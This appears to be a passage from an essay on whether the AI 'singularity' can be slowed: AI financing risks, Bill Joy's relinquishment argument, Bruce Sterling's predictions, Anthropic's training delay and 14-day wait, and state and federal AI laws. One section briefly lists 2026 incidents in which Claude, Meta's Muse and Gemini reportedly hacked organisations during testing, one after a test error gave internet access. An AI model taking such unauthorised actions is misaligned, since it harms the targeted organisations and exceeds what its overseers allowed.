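The accounts also partly support Sterling. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly.

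Anthropic lost much less, $567 million before financing costs and accounting charges, but it had made an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. At the third quarter's rate, it would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover its $895 billion of commitments, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast.

The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the world's financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips.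 Both companies then look healthier than they would if the money had to come from customers. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* also mentions a stock market fall in November large enough for the president to intervene.

This looks more like Sterling's 2004 comparison with the dot-com bubble than his 2013 claim, because a bubble forms when too many people want to pay for something.

A crash would slow the process. Suppose, for illustration, that automating AI research requires ten times as much computing power as the world has now. The supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach the required level in just under two years. If investors fled and growth fell to 41 per cent a year, the pace of Moore's law, getting there would take nearly seven. A five-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone trying to write laws or make the systems safer.

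But the returns to research don't depend on share prices. If doubling the software's efficiency makes the next doubling come sooner, it will still do so after a crash, and the laboratories that survive will still own their chips. A crash might even provide the experiment that economists lack, a test of whether software progress keeps speeding up when the stock of chips stops growing. The test wouldn't be clean, since companies short of cash would have to use more of their chips to serve customers and fewer for research.

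The cause of the crash also matters. If customers cancelled their contracts because AI agents couldn't do the work, that would be evidence against the premise that machines can take over difficult intellectual jobs. A crash caused by rising interest rates would not be evidence either way about whether AI can do research.

### Joy's proposal to stop

A lack of money probably won't stop the process for good, but people might decide to stop it. Joy made the best-known case for that. He dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Kurzweil told him that humans would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious, but this didn't comfort Joy much.

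A passage in a book by Kurzweil troubled Joy. It argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually people would depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Nobody would need to want this outcome for it to happen. Joy turned the page and found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

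Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. He considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, but rejected both. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he thought came from a sensible calculation. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them may end up arming its enemies. Nations wrote the ban into a treaty in 1972. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. AI also has a great many paying customers, which biological weapons did not.

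Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that honest researchers would stop and the work would go underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which scientists give up one dangerous thing and carry on with the rest. His example was a guideline against building nanomachines that can reproduce in the natural environment.

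Joy thought verification would be hard, because the new technologies were commercial and needed no large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. But training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them from one company, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find those buildings more easily than a biology laboratory in a garage. This advantage may not last, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, and anyone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train it.

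### Sterling's routes, twenty-two years later

According to Brand, Sterling in 2004 described three ways the singularity might be slowed. Scientists might learn to honour restraint, commerce might strip science of its prestige, or a disaster might bring in a harsh world government.

Scientists have not reversed their order of prestige. In 2024 the Nobel prizes in both physics and chemistry went to work on AI, and Geoffrey Hinton received his for helping to invent neural networks, not for his later warnings about them. The open letter suggests, however, that restraint has become respectable inside the companies. Investors also seemed to reward it on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a delay to its next model, although a newly listed share can jump for many reasons.

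Commerce has sped up research instead of slowing it, although Sterling was right that it would make scientists more secretive. For example, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report for commercial reasons. But companies used money to attract scientists despite any lost glamour, and they also spent it on chips.

No AI system has levelled a city, so nobody has tested the steel cage. There have been smaller incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026 besides the break-in at Hugging Face:

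- In July Anthropic announced, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- In August Meta's Muse AI hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it access to the internet.
- In September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It disclosed this after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Companies responded far more mildly than Sterling's world government would have. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns, but it had released Astra 6.2 by late November. Nobody has called for detentions at Guantanamo, which is unsurprising because these incidents did limited damage and most happened during tests.

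Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who was speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article notes that such short timescales remain unusual even among the people who fear AI most. Waiting for a disaster is a bad plan in any case, because it only works if the disaster is bad enough to change politics but still leaves somebody in charge.

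### Six weeks

The clearest act of restraint so far is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would move from November to January at the earliest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

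Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

The figure depends on the group's assumptions, but two things would keep it small. Other companies keep training, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so when the big run starts, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. A delay that hurts Anthropic considerably may therefore barely slow the world's fastest developers.

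Another measure in Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), sounds even smaller but may be more interesting. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. This is almost exactly the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil recommended, and it applies directly to the feedback loop.

A fixed wait matters more as the loop gets faster. If a new generation of models takes three months, 14 days adds about 15 per cent. If a generation takes one month, the wait adds nearly half, and if researchers cut the rest of the process to almost nothing, the company could still complete only 26 generations a year. The rule slows development only a little now, but it would become a strict limit in the situation people fear. Anthropic would also have the strongest reason to abandon it then, because a competitor without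 the rule would be pulling ahead.

Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could all pause for roughly that long before losing the lead he wants to keep. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By Amodei's reasoning, no country could do that alone, so it would need an agreement that includes China and a way to check that everyone complies.

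Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. The proposal is a useful start on Joy's verification problem, since checking requires a measurement. But developers also make models more capable after pretraining, and pretraining perplexity wouldn't show those gains.

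### Whether institutions would stand by

Someone who heard Sterling in 2004 thought his key point was that a singularity happens only if many people and institutions let it. Institutions have not been entirely passive. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, whose courage Joy thought any verification system would need. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

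These laws help outsiders find out what the companies are doing, but they don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. Mother Jones points out that until the audit rules take effect, groups such as METR get inside access only if a company invites them.

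Congress has stronger proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and in November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

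In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Slowness describes the problem better than passivity does. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. At that pace, 18 months would bring three years of progress at the old rate, and more if the loop strengthens. Fist and Khan therefore want the government to prepare now, with measures that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

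Competition makes it harder for each of these institutions to act. A company that believes everyone should slow down may still speed up, because if it stopped alone it would lose its lead and barely change the date of the singularity. A law that binds every American company would remove that excuse at home, but politicians could then make the same excuse about China. The singularity can therefore happen even if every institution sees it coming, as long as each waits for another to stop first.

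Competition is only part of the explanation. Joy noted that American physicists began work on the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one, and that they carried on after Germany surrendered. He put this down to momentum, since the first test was almost ready. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the United States dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". An agreement with China would remove the best argument for racing, but somebody at each company would still have to tell the researchers to stop when they were nearly finished.
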